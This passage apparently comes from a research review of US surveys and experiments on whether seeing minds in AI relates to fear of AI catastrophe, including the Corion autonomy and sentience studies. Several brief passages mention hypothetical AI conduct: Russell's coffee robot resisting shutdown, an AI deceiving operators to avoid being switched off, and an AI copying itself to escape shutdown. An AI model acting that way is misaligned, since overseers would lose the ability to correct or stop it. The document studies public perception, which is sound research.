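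Pew Research Center's 2026 survey found that chatbot use among US adults had risen from 33% to 49% in two years, but the available surveys show no lasting rise in how much mind people attribute to AI. In the AIMS surveys, the share of people who said that sentient AI exists barely changed between 2021 and late 2024. Average ratings of four mental capacities in AI rose from 45.5 in 2021 to about 48.5 in 2023. The 2024 index was 45.6 in the representative sample, almost exactly the 2021 figure, if it covers the same four capacities. Pauketat and her co-authors advise caution about these trends. Colombatto and her colleagues found that average ratings of ChatGPT's consciousness fell from 25.6 in July 2023 to 21.5 a year later. They suspect that their two samples differed, and doubt that growing use made people more sceptical.

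Chen and colleagues see a longer-term increase, because their participants attributed more mental capacities to LLMs than people had attributed to computers and robots in research published in 2017. But LLMs can hold a conversation, which few computers or robots could do then, so the machines may have changed more than the public's readiness to see minds in them.

A flat trend doesn't rule out a moderate effect of use. Suppose using a chatbot convinced one user in ten that sentient AI exists. With a third of adults using chatbots, the national share saying so would rise by about three percentage points, which is roughly the margin of error for a comparison between two AIMS surveys. The growth in use from 33% to 49% would add less than two points more. An effect of that size would matter for the people concerned but would be very hard to detect in the national figures, especially if news coverage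 was making other people more sceptical.

The published AIMS results also stop in 2024, so they miss most of the growth that Pew recorded. The 2025 wave should cover part of it, but each wave has different respondents. To see whether individuals' views change as they use chatbots more, researchers would need to question the same people repeatedly, as Colombatto, Birch and Fleming recommend, and ask separately about companion apps and ordinary chatbots.

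## Do people who see minds in AI worry more about catastrophe?

In the American surveys that measure both, people who see more mind in AI tend to worry less about the harm it might do, but the link is weak. Most of the questions are about harm in general rather than human extinction.

### Why the link could go either way

A machine with a mind could seem more dangerous because it could decide to hurt people. Someone who thinks a chatbot merely predicts the next word may see nothing in it to fear. Gray, Gray and Wegner found that people think characters with more agency deserve more punishment, which suggests that people also think them more capable of doing wrong. Science fiction often makes the same connection. *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2025) gives the example of *The Terminator*, in which an AI system becomes self-aware and starts a war against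 humans. The paper also cites experiments in which participants felt more threatened by robots that had human-like bodies or that outperformed people.

But a machine with a mind could also seem more trustworthy. People get along largely by working out what others think and want, and they may expect to do the same with a chatbot. A chatbot that understands what people value may seem less likely to harm them by accident than a machine that blindly follows instructions. People who treat a chatbot as a friend presumably don't expect it to wipe out humanity.

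Both effects could also occur at once, in different people or even in the same person, and largely cancel out in a survey.

### The most direct test

The 2023 AIMS supplement asked the same 1,099 US adults about the risks of AI and about the minds of LLMs. Pauketat and colleagues combined the answers into several indices, including these:

| Index | What it averages |
|---|---|
| AI risk | Agreement that AI is likely to cause human extinction, that AI safety is one of the world's most important issues, and that humanity will be able to control powerful AI (reversed, so that disagreeing raises the score) |
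| Perceived threat | Agreement that robots/AIs may be harmful to the respondent, to people in the USA, and to future generations |
| LLM mind attribution | Ratings of current LLMs on fourteen capacities, from having feelings to seeking power |

People who scored high on risk also tended to score high on threat. Those with higher scores on either measure tended to attribute less mind to LLMs, trust AI less, have weaker positive feelings about it, such as admiration and excitement, and care less about how AIs are treated. People who wanted to ban sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids showed the same pattern.

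Pauketat and her co-authors describe these results as two clusters of attitudes, one about risk and one about morality. They suspect that warnings about AI make people less willing to consider its welfare, but they say only experiments could establish this. The clusters are not strict opposites, since people who agreed that "reality matches science fiction" saw slightly more risk in AI but also trusted it more and felt more positive about it.

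### How far the indices create the result

Part of the negative link may come from the mind index itself, which counts friendliness, upholding human values and maintaining human-safe goals as signs of a mind. Someone who says that LLMs maintain human-safe goals is nearly saying that they are not dangerous. These capacities would therefore produce a negative correlation with threat even if seeing a mind in AI had no effect on fear. "Seeking power" probably has the opposite effect, but it is only one capacity.

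The average can also hide differences between capacities. People who think LLMs seek power might be more afraid than others, and people who think LLMs are rational might be less afraid. If so, the correlation for the whole index would mostly depend on how many capacities of each kind the researchers included.

The risk index averages three beliefs that don't have to go together. Anthis and colleagues report the shares who agreed with each, leaving out people with no opinion:

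| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| AI safety is one of the world's most important issues | 72.4% |
| Humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems | 57.2% |
| AI is likely to cause human extinction | 47.9% |

A person might consider AI safety very important because driverless cars could crash. Another might consider it important but believe that engineers are handling it well. Neither expects a catastrophe, but both would score higher on the index than someone who never thinks about the subject.

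The threat index is more consistent, but it is also broader. People who fear losing their job or their privacy could agree that AI "may be harmful to me personally", and "may be" is a low bar for any technology. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, give the average answer to each statement in the supplement, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

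| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| AI is likely to cause human extinction | 3.86 |
| Robots/AIs may be harmful to me personally | 4.39 |
| Robots/AIs may be harmful to people in the USA | 4.94 |
| Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations | 5.07 |

People agreed much more readily that AI may do harm than that it will probably end humanity. Still, their answers to the four statements were closely related. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer a set of questions, was 0.88, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.65 between pairs of statements. Perceived threat is therefore a reasonable stand-in for catastrophic risk concern when nothing better is available, though many people score high on it without expecting extinction.

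### A test without the friendly capacities

The main AIMS surveys of 2021 and 2023 avoid the problem with the mind index, because they asked about only four capacities (analytic thinking, rationality, emotions and feelings). In *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI*, Pauketat and colleagues pooled the answers of all 2,401 respondents and correlated three measures with perceived threat:

| Measure | Correlation with perceived threat |
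|---|---|
| Mind attribution: how far current AIs have the four capacities | −0.15 |
| Techno-animism: whether artificial beings contain a spirit and can interact with other spirits | −0.13 |
| Anthropomorphism: how far robots, computers, AIs and digital simulations have consciousness, intentions and so on | −0.10 |

Anthropomorphism is still negatively linked with threat when the friendly capacities are left out, so they can't be the whole explanation. "Being rational" is still something of a compliment, but having "a mind of its own", an item in the anthropomorphism measure, isn't obviously one. If the typical American thought machines with minds were like those in *The Terminator*, anthropomorphism and threat should have risen together.

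A correlation of −0.15 is close to what Schäfer and Schwarz consider a medium effect, but it corresponds to only about 2% of the variation in perceived threat. If the relation is linear, people who rate AI's mental capacities 24 points higher than others on the 0–100 scale would score, on average, only a quarter of a point lower on the seven-point threat scale. Many people must therefore see a lot of mind in AI and also feel threatened by it.

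Careless answers are unlikely to have produced the correlation. People who answer at random would average 50 for mind attribution, above the sample's average of 46.2, and 4 for threat, below its average of 4.52. They would therefore create a negative correlation, but only of about −0.01 even if they made up a fifth of the sample.

Experience with AI also explains little of the correlation between mind attribution and threat. People with more exposure to AI attributed more mind to it (0.40) and felt slightly less threatened (−0.08). Among people with equal exposure, the correlation would still be about −0.13. Political views explain even less of it. Conservatives felt more threatened (0.17) but attributed almost as much mind to AI as liberals did.

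### Trust as a possible explanation

A general liking for AI may matter more. Someone who enjoys using AI may readily credit it with a mind and dismiss warnings about it, without either opinion causing the other. In their supplement, Bullock and colleagues report a correlation of −0.43 between trust in AI systems and perceived risk, which they measured with the four statements about extinction and harm.

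If mind attribution and threat were connected only through trust, trust and mind attribution would have to correlate at about 0.35 to produce the −0.15 in the main surveys (0.35 × −0.43 = −0.15). That is plausible, since the two attitudes tended to rise together in the supplement. The estimate is rough because it combines different surveys and slightly different measures, but it shows that an ordinary liking for AI could account for the whole link.

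Seeing a mind in AI could also lead people to trust it and therefore fear it less. Researchers can't tell this apart from a general liking for AI from a single survey. In Chen and colleagues' video experiment, the viewers who attributed the most mind to LLMs were not the most trusting, which is some evidence against this explanation.

Fear might also affect whether people see minds in AI. Pauketat and her co-authors suggest in their report on the supplement that feeling threatened may make people less likely to see minds in LLMs. A person who thinks AI should be shut down has some reason not to regard it as a being that could object.

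A different kind of threat may have the opposite relation to mind attribution. The AIMS questions are about harm, but people can also feel that machines threaten human uniqueness, as an artist might when a robot paints well. *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI* describes a 2022 study by Pauketat and Anthis in which people who felt this threat more strongly attributed more mind to AI. This may help explain why human-like robots made people feel threatened in experiments, while AIMS respondents who saw more mind in AI felt less threatened.

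### What perceived risk does to policy views

Bullock and colleagues used two indices to examine which people support restrictions on AI. One measured support for slowing AI development, and the other measured support for banning smarter-than-human AI, data centres large enough to train it, and sentience in AIs. Their analysis did not include how far people see minds in AI.

Perceived risk was the strongest predictor of support for both slowing development and bans. Among people with the same demographic traits and the same trust in government, AI companies and AI systems, the model predicts that someone who scores 1.6 points (one standard deviation) higher on perceived risk will score about 0.8 points higher on support for slowing development and 1.0 points higher on support for bans, both on seven-point scales. Adding perceived risk to the model raised the share of variation it explained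 from 28% to 46% for slowing development and from 20% to 46% for bans.

If the whole −0.15 is causal, a rise of one standard deviation in mind attribution would lower perceived threat by 0.15 standard deviations. This would lower support for bans by about 0.09 standard deviations (0.15 × 0.59), or roughly 0.15 points out of seven, which is very small. In the main surveys, the direct correlation between mind attribution and support for banning sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids is also small, at −0.12. Even if a growing belief in AI minds reduced fear, it would therefore be unlikely to change public support for regulation very much that way.

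### Why groups can show the opposite pattern

Comparisons between whole groups seem to contradict all this. Mind attribution rose between the 2021 and 2023 AIMS surveys, and so did perceived threat. Anthis and colleagues give the share of people with an opinion who agreed that AI may be harmful to each group:

| May be harmful to... | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Me personally | 50.7% | 58.7% |
| People in the USA | 64.5% | 70.4% |
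| Future generations | 69.2% | 74.7% |

The two samples from late 2024 differed in the same way. Pauketat and colleagues report that the sample from Ipsos and other panels, which attributed more mind to AI than the Prolific sample, also scored higher on perceived threat (4.72 against 4.47). These averages alone might suggest that seeing minds in AI frightens people.

But groups and individuals can differ in opposite ways here too, as they did with AI use and mind attribution. In this invented example, threat rises along with mind attribution even though people who see more mind feel less threatened in both years:

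| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average threat among people who see little mind | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Average threat among people who see much mind | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Share of people who see much mind | 40% | 50% |
| Average threat for everyone | 4.44 | 4.70 |

In each year, people who see much mind in AI score 0.4 points lower on threat than those who don't. From the first year to the second, something else raises everyone's score by 0.3 points. The share of people who see much mind in AI also grows, which slightly reduces the overall rise. If that share had stayed at 40%, the average threat score in the second year would have been 4.74.

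The same thing could easily have happened in the real surveys. ChatGPT was released between them, and in March 2023, a month before the second survey began, more than 1,000 technology leaders called for a six-month pause in advanced AI development in a widely publicised open letter. Such news could have made people think AI was both more capable and more dangerous.

The changes in mind attribution were also too small to matter much. Average ratings of the four capacities rose by about three points between 2021 and 2023, which should have lowered perceived threat by about 0.03 points, based on the relation across individuals. The five-point difference between the 2024 samples should have made the Ipsos respondents feel about 0.05 points less threatened than the Prolific ones, but they felt 0.25 points more threatened. Other differences between the groups must have far outweighed any effect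 of mind attribution.

The two trends also differed between 2021 and 2024. Mind attribution in the 2024 Ipsos sample was back to about its 2021 level, but the average threat score was 4.72, compared with 4.52 for the main surveys of 2021 and 2023 combined. The average for 2021 alone was presumably below 4.52. The supplement's average was about 4.80, which may partly reflect its emphasis on risk.

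It's less clear why the Prolific sample scored lower on both measures. Given the measured differences between the samples, its members should have felt about 0.1 points *more* threatened than the Ipsos respondents. Prolific members may be more sceptical by temperament, and so doubt both that AI has feelings and that it will kill everyone, which would lower both scores. Liking AI, by contrast, would make people more likely to see feelings in it but less likely to feel threatened. Perhaps scepticism explains most of the difference between the samples, while people within each sample differ mainly in how much they like AI.

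### What people expect from a world with sentient AI

Seeing more mind in AI could lead people to worry about what humans will do to machines rather than what machines will do to humans. In the main surveys of 2021 and 2023, people imagined a future in which sentient AIs had become widespread. They then rated six statements about it from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much"). Pauketat and colleagues compared the answers with mind attribution and perceived threat:

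| In this future... | Average | Correlation with mind attribution | Correlation with perceived threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists use AIs as research subjects | 3.43 | 0.34 | −0.05 |
| People exploit AIs for their labour | 3.25 | 0.28 | −0.01 |
| It is important to reduce the percentage of unhappy AIs | 3.05 | 0.44 | −0.06 |
| AI welfare is an important social issue | 2.94 | 0.49 | −0.14 |
| Advocacy for AI rights is necessary | 2.93 | 0.51 | −0.18 |
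| People treat AIs cruelly | 2.79 | 0.36 | −0.01 |

People who attributed more mind to current AIs expected more mistreatment of future ones and were more likely to think AI welfare would matter. These links were two to three times as strong as the link between mind attribution and threat. They remained when the researchers controlled for demographic traits, anthropomorphism, techno-animism and several other variables.

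How threatened people felt by AI was almost unrelated to whether they expected humans to exploit sentient AIs or treat them cruelly. This is a little surprising, since someone who expects humans to abuse sentient machines might also expect the machines to fight back. When Pauketat and her co-authors controlled for the other variables, people who felt more threatened expected more cruelty, but the effect was tiny. None of the six statements concerned AIs harming humans, so the survey can't show whether people who see minds in AI expect a revolt.

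The links with mind attribution may also be weaker than they look. People used sliders to rate both AI's mind and the six statements, and those who saw more mind gave higher ratings to all six. Someone who habitually drags sliders to the right would appear to see a lot of mind in AI and to expect everything on the list. The threat questions instead had labelled answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", so this habit would affect their link with mind attribution less.

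In a later survey, people who worried more about AI itself suffering also tended to worry more about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans in nearly everything. *Study Report*, by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, describes how 403 Americans rated sixteen concerns about AI in October 2025, from "not at all concerned" to "extremely concerned". Every concern correlated positively with every other, and the average correlation was 0.48.

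This doesn't necessarily contradict the AIMS supplement, where people who cared more about the treatment of AIs saw less risk. The AIMS respondents said how people ought to treat AIs, whereas the Clearer Thinking participants said how worried they were, and some people worry about most things. Worrying about AI suffering is also different from believing that AI suffers. AI suffering ranked lowest of the sixteen concerns, and Travis M. suggests that many participants thought it improbable or outside their moral concern.

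### How many people expect a catastrophe

Many more Americans expect AI to cause human extinction than think ChatGPT is sentient. In the 2023 supplement, 47.9% of people with an opinion agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, while 10% of respondents said that ChatGPT was sentient. Even if everyone in that 10% expected extinction, most people who expected it did not say ChatGPT was sentient, so they must have had some other reason.

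A person can fear that people will use AI to do terrible things, such as design a virus, without thinking that the AI wants anything. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, commented that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

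The level of concern depends heavily on the question, as do answers about consciousness. The supplement also included a question from the polling company YouGov about the possibility that AI will end the human race, and 51.5% said they were very or somewhat concerned, compared with 46% in YouGov's own poll that April. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could be very concerned about it and still disagree that it is likely.

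In September 2026, Politico published a poll that produced a larger figure. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's own summary, which was that "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day". The research firm Public First had surveyed 2,064 US adults online from 13 to 15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the answers that make up the 63%:

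| View | Share |
|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |
| AI poses a significant risk of destroying humanity | 20% |
| AI poses a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 26% |

People can see a "moderate risk" without expecting the end of the world, so the share who consider it more likely than not could be well below 63%. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* describes the figure more exactly, as the share who see *at least* a moderate risk. The poll's timing may also have raised the figure. The Blaze notes that the poll took place while warnings from current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic were making headlines.

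The Politico question differs from those asked in 2023, so it can't show how far concern has grown. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* provides a better comparison. It reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed (45% and 44%). Concern was also higher on the left in the Politico results, where the three answers add up to 72% of respondents on the left and 61% on the right.

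In the AIMS surveys of 2021 and 2023, by contrast, conservatives felt more threatened by AI than liberals did. The people who worry most about AI may therefore be a different group now than in 2023. The newly worried liberals might see as little mind in AI as the people who felt threatened in the earlier surveys, or they might worry because newer systems seem to act with purposes of their own. The correlation of −0.15 predates this change, so it may not describe opinion in 2026.

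## Whether perceived autonomy matters more than perceived feeling

The best-known arguments for AI catastrophe start from a system that pursues a goal, and they don't require it to feel anything. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computing power and influence, and a system can reach almost none once someone has switched it off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. The robot has a reason to stop people from turning it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off, and it can act on that reason without fearing death.

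Someone who accepts this argument could be sure that AI has no consciousness and still expect a disaster, while someone else could believe that chatbots have feelings and see no danger in them. A survey that gives each person a single score for mind attribution may therefore miss the beliefs that matter most for fear.

### Four combinations of autonomy and feeling

| Feels? | Acts on its own aims? | Example of the view | Possible attitude to catastrophe |
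|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | A chatbot is an elaborate autocomplete | Little fear of AI itself, perhaps some of the people who use it |
| No | Yes | An AI feels nothing but will deceive its operators to avoid being shut down | Strong fear |
| Yes | No | A companion app suffers when users insult it but can only reply | No fear, perhaps pity |
| Yes | Yes | An AI has emotions and makes its own plans, like Samantha in the film *Her* | Depends on whether its aims seem friendly |

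A machine that feels but has no aims is the hardest of these to picture. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of organoid intelligence, which is computing with lab-grown brain tissue. Few survey respondents will have come across it. If most people who see feeling in a machine also assume that it acts for itself, researchers will struggle to separate the two beliefs in a survey.

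Averaging over many capacities makes this even harder. In the 2023 AIMS supplement, where people who saw more mind in LLMs felt less threatened, only three of the fourteen capacities clearly concerned self-direction. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of these three correlated at 0.15 with fear of extinction, each of the eight cognitive and relational capacities correlated with it at −0.15, and the other three were unrelated to it. If the fourteen ratings correlated with one another at 0.5 on average, the whole index would correlate with fear at about −0.07. People who saw more mind in AI overall would then tend to be slightly less afraid, even though those who saw more self-direction in it would tend to be more afraid.

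### An assistant called Corion

Pauketat, Shank and their co-authors separated autonomy from sentience by inventing an AI and varying its description. They defined autonomy as the capacity to govern oneself and sentience as the capacity to sense and feel.

They began with three pilot studies of 374 people to find out what "autonomy" and "sentience" mean to the public. Participants associated autonomy with independence, freedom and making decisions. They associated sentience mostly with pain, pleasure and moods, but also with self-awareness and free will, so the everyday idea of sentience includes some autonomy.

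In the four main experiments, 2,702 US adults recruited through Prolific read about Corion, a "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems and looks up information. Each description consisted of seven statements and a short story about a cool breeze:

| Version of Corion | Example of a statement | What happened when the breeze cooled the room |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Can turn itself on at any time | It turned itself on, dropped its calculations and chose to read about wind and heat |
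| Not autonomous | Can never turn itself on | It stayed off until someone needed a new calculation |
| Sentient | Has a wide range of moods and emotions | It felt intense pleasure and stayed content long afterwards |
| Not sentient | Has no moods or emotions | It felt nothing |

All participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime after its colleagues had stopped working. They rated Corion's autonomy, its sentience and its mind in general. The rating of mind in general covered both emotional and cognitive capacities. Participants also said how people should treat AI in general, whether it may harm them personally, other Americans or future generations, and whether to ban certain advanced technologies.

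Experiment 1 (254 people) varied only autonomy, and Experiment 2 (256) varied only sentience. Experiment 3 (741) and Experiment 4 (1,451) varied both, so a participant might read about a Corion with both qualities, one or neither. Experiment 4 also dropped the words "autonomy" and "sentience" from the descriptions, in case the labels had affected the answers.

The table gives the effect of each quality in standard deviations, with "n.s." for effects that were not statistically significant. The figures for Experiments 3 and 4 are approximate conversions of the published test statistics.

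| Outcome | Autonomy, Exp. 1 | Autonomy, Exp. 3 | Autonomy, Exp. 4 | Sentience, Exp. 2 | Sentience, Exp. 3 | Sentience, Exp. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind in general | 1.47 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 2.14 | 2.48 | 1.96 |
| Moral concern for AI | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.24 | n.s. | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Perceived threat | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.32 | n.s. | n.s. |
| Support for bans | n.s. | n.s. | n.s. | 0.30 | −0.15 | n.s. |

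Sentience did far more than autonomy to make Corion seem to have a mind. Both qualities raised moral concern. In Experiment 4, people showed the least concern when Corion had neither quality, and only slightly more concern when it had both than when it had one.

By contrast, autonomy raised perceived threat in all three experiments that varied autonomy, while sentience raised threat only in Experiment 2. Participants in that experiment read nothing about Corion's autonomy, but those who read that it was sentient rated its autonomy about 37 points higher on a 100-point scale. They may have felt threatened because they assumed that a machine with feelings would act for itself. In Experiments 3 and 4, where participants read whether Corion was autonomous, sentience had no detectable effect on threat.

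Pauketat and colleagues favour this explanation, and an exploratory analysis of Experiment 4 supports it. They also mention another explanation: ChatGPT came out before Experiment 3, and the news coverage may have changed how people react to the idea of sentient AI. Sentience increased support for bans in one experiment, reduced it in the next and had no effect in the last, which is a reason for caution here.

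### How much the Corion experiments say about fear

The effects on threat scores are small. Even in Experiment 1, autonomy raised the score by only about half a point out of seven, and in the largest experiment it raised it by roughly 0.2 points. It is also uncertain whether autonomy matters more than sentience. Pooling Experiments 3 and 4 gives an effect of about 0.15 standard deviations for autonomy and at most 0.05 for sentience, but chance could produce a gap of that size in samples like these.

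However, the design may understate the effect of autonomy. Participants read about one assistant and then judged the threat from AI in general, so Corion could have alarmed them without changing their view of other AIs. Corion was also a very mild case, since it used its freedom to read about the weather. An AI that copied itself to another computer to avoid being shut down would be closer to what arguments for AI catastrophe describe, and would probably frighten people more.

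Participants rated harm, which is much broader than extinction. Pauketat and her co-authors add that their questions don't distinguish danger to jobs or lives from danger to people's sense of being special. They cite research suggesting that people feel more threatened when nonhumans show capacities thought to be unique to humans, such as autonomy, than when they show capacities that animals also have, such as feeling pain. If this applies to machines, some of the reaction to an autonomous Corion may have come from feeling less special as humans.

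Autonomy did not detectably raise support for bans, which is less surprising if it affects support only by making people feel threatened. Threat and support for bans correlated at about 0.5 in these experiments, so autonomy's effect on support in Experiment 1 should then have been about half its effect on threat (0.28), or 0.14 standard deviations. The observed effect was 0.12, which an experiment of 254 people can't distinguish from zero.

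The results also show why a general mind score is a poor guide to fear. Such a score mostly reflects how much feeling people see. Sentience raised it about three times as much as autonomy did in the last two experiments, and it correlated with ratings of Corion's sentience at 0.84 or more in every experiment. But sentience had little or no effect on perceived threat once participants knew whether Corion was autonomous.

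But the experiments don't explain why mind attribution and threat are negatively correlated in the AIMS surveys, since neither quality reduced the sense of threat in any of the four experiments. The negative correlation probably comes from differences between people, such as how much they already like AI, which random assignment evens out across groups.

A 2025 study by the psychologists Kitchens and Meier, cited by Pauketat and her co-authors, does suggest that feeling can add to fear. It found that an AI with both cognitive and emotional capacities was scarier than an AI with only one of the two. The study was about fear and existential threat, so it is closer to catastrophic risk concern than the Corion questions are. But it compared cognitive and emotional capacities, and being able to think is not the same as acting independently. Adding emotions to a clever machine may lead people to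 assume that it also wants things, as Experiment 2 suggests.

### Autonomy and darker beliefs about AI

Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025), in *Suspicious of AI?*, studied the more extreme belief that AI will oppress humanity or that the authorities will use it to do so. They expected people to believe this more readily if they saw AI as highly autonomous and as having little interdependence with humans.

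A survey of 300 people supported both predictions. The researchers then manipulated the two qualities in experiments with 400 people each, and repeated one of the experiments with 400 people in the United States and 397 in China. *Suspicious of AI?* reports that greater autonomy increased the conspiracy beliefs, and that in most cases a greater perceived threat to society accounted for the effect statistically.

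Oppression of humanity is much closer to a catastrophe than harm in general, but beliefs about it cover two different dangers. One is that AI will turn on people, and the other is that the authorities will use it to control them. The second doesn't require AI to have aims of its own, and a perfectly obedient AI would serve the authorities better. Perceived autonomy may therefore raise suspicion of AI in general as well as the specific fear that machines will turn on people.

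The preprint *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media (AOSM) Concept Increases Perception* comes closest to measuring fear of catastrophe. It reports that learning about "AI-only social media", platforms where autonomous AI agents talk to one another without people taking part, made people see AI as more of an existential threat, especially if they used AI heavily. This result can't be attributed to autonomy alone, because the idea of agents talking out of human sight also suggests secrecy, lost control and perhaps a social life.

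### Wanting to keep going

Many arguments for catastrophe center on an AI that resists being switched off. In *How AI’s Self-Prolongation Influences People’s Perceptions of Its Autonomous Mind*, Vuong, La and colleagues (2023) examined whether people who think an AI wants to continue functioning also think it has a mind of its own.

They analysed answers that other researchers had collected in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, from 266 US residents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each respondent had chosen one of four prompts and described a personal encounter with an AI. *People's self-reported encounters of Perceiving Mind in Artificial Intelligence*, which presents the data, gives counts for only some of the prompts. In the first of two surveys, 63 of 159 people described an AI doing something unexpected or surprising. In the second, only 14 of 107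 described one that seemed to feel pain, pleasure or distress.

Respondents then rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the AI "seeks continued functioning" and that it "has a mind of its own". People who agreed more with one agreed more with the other, and the link was stronger among those more familiar with AI. In the model that Vuong and colleagues fitted, moving from the lowest to the highest rating for continued functioning goes with this change in the rating for having a mind:

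| Familiarity with AI | Lowest rating for continued functioning | Highest rating for continued functioning |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely familiar | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Not familiar at all | 1.4 | 2.5 |

This finding is a correlation, despite the word "influences" in the paper's title. People may infer a mind from an apparent wish to survive, as Vuong and his co-authors suggest, or they may first decide that an AI has a mind and then assume that it wants to survive. The two questions also overlap, since an AI that seeks anything already sounds as if it has a mind. The evidence about familiarity is weaker still, because the model had no separate term for familiarity. It could have shown much the same pattern if people who knew AI well saw more mind in it, whatever they thought about its wish to survive.

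The analysis did not include fear. Someone who thinks an AI wants to keep running might find this sinister or touching. Vuong and his co-authors suggest worrying less about Skynet, the AI in *The Terminator*, than about the person controlling a powerful AI. Their study does support one step in the argument, that people connect a drive to survive with having a mind of one's own. The mind attribution score in the main AIMS surveys covers only thinking and feeling, so it would not capture that connection.

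### The uncanny valley of mind

Other research suggests that machines disturb people by seeming to feel, not by seeming autonomous. It builds on the "uncanny valley", the idea that robots become creepy when they look almost but not quite human. Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, who co-wrote the 2007 study of experience and agency, argued in *Feeling Robots and Human Zombies* (2012) that such robots are creepy because they seem able to feel.

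In the first experiment, people watched a video of a robot's head, either from the front, where it had a human-like face, or from behind, where its wiring showed. Those who saw the face felt more uneasy and thought the robot more capable of experience. Perceived experience helped to explain the unease, but perceived agency did not. The second experiment described a powerful computer with no face. People found it more unnerving when it was described as able to feel than when it was described as able to plan and act, or simply as a powerful machine.

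Jan-Philipp Stein and Peter Ohler took the idea further in *Venturing into the Uncanny Valley of Mind* (2017). They used virtual reality to show 92 people the same recorded scene, in which two digital characters had an emotional and sympathetic conversation. Some participants believed humans controlled the characters, and others believed a computer did. The researchers also varied whether the characters were supposedly following a script or acting on their own. Participants found the scene eeriest when they thought the characters were autonomous AIs.

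This result depends on autonomy as well as feeling, though it is often read as evidence that feeling in a machine is unsettling. The characters expressed the same emotions in every version. A computer might seem to feel something if it comes up with sympathetic lines itself, but not if it recites lines someone has written. The characters' autonomy may be what made their feelings seem real.

Unpredictable behaviour can be creepy too. *Parental Acceptance of Children’s Storytelling Robots* says a robot can seem eerie when it suddenly starts talking, perhaps because of a bug, and notes that unpredictable actions particularly unsettled parents because their children were involved. The paper also suggests that seeing more feeling in a robot tends to make people see more agency in it, and vice versa. The Corion experiments found the same effect in both directions.

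Unease of this kind differs from expecting a catastrophe. Gray and Wegner asked people how uneasy, unnerved and creeped out they felt, which measures a feeling rather than a prediction. The difference is clearer in their third experiment, which found that people are also unnerved by a *human* who cannot feel. A man without feelings and a computer with them have little in common as dangers, but both violate what people expect of humans and machines. Concern about catastrophic risk is a belief about what AI will do, and a person can hold it while finding ChatGPT pleasant to talk to.

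Eeriness and expectations of catastrophe could still be connected. People who find machines with feelings creepy may be more willing to believe warnings about them, or may reject AI in general and agree with any statement that it is harmful. To find out, researchers would need to measure both in the same people. A strong link would help explain why Kitchens and Meier's AI was scarier when it had emotions as well as intelligence.

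### A test that the AIMS data allow

Researchers could use the 2023 AIMS supplement to test whether seeing goals in AI goes with fear of extinction. The same 1,099 people rated LLMs on the three self-direction capacities (power, motivations and goals) and said how likely they thought AI was to cause human extinction. Pauketat and colleagues have published the data, but their report correlates only the full fourteen-capacity index with risk and threat. They leave to future research how the self-direction capacities relate to fears of existential risk.

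An analyst could average the three self-direction ratings and correlate the result with the extinction item, then do the same for the cognitive and relational ratings and for the feeling ratings. With this many respondents, each correlation would have a margin of error of about 0.06. People who give one high rating tend to give others, so the analyst should then put all three averages in one regression, along with trust in AI. That would show whether, among people who trust AI equally and see the same amount of intelligence and feeling in LLMs, those who see more goals are more afraid.

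If autonomy is what frightens people, those who see more self-direction in chatbots should be more afraid of extinction, while how much feeling they see should make little difference. If people's survey answers mainly reflect how much they like AI, higher scores on all three averages may go with less fear until the analyst controls for trust.

People who already fear AI may agree that it is "seeking power" because the phrase sounds like an accusation, so the analyst should repeat the test with motivations and goals alone. Even then, a positive correlation would not show that seeing goals in AI causes fear, because someone already convinced that AI will destroy humanity may conclude that it must want to.
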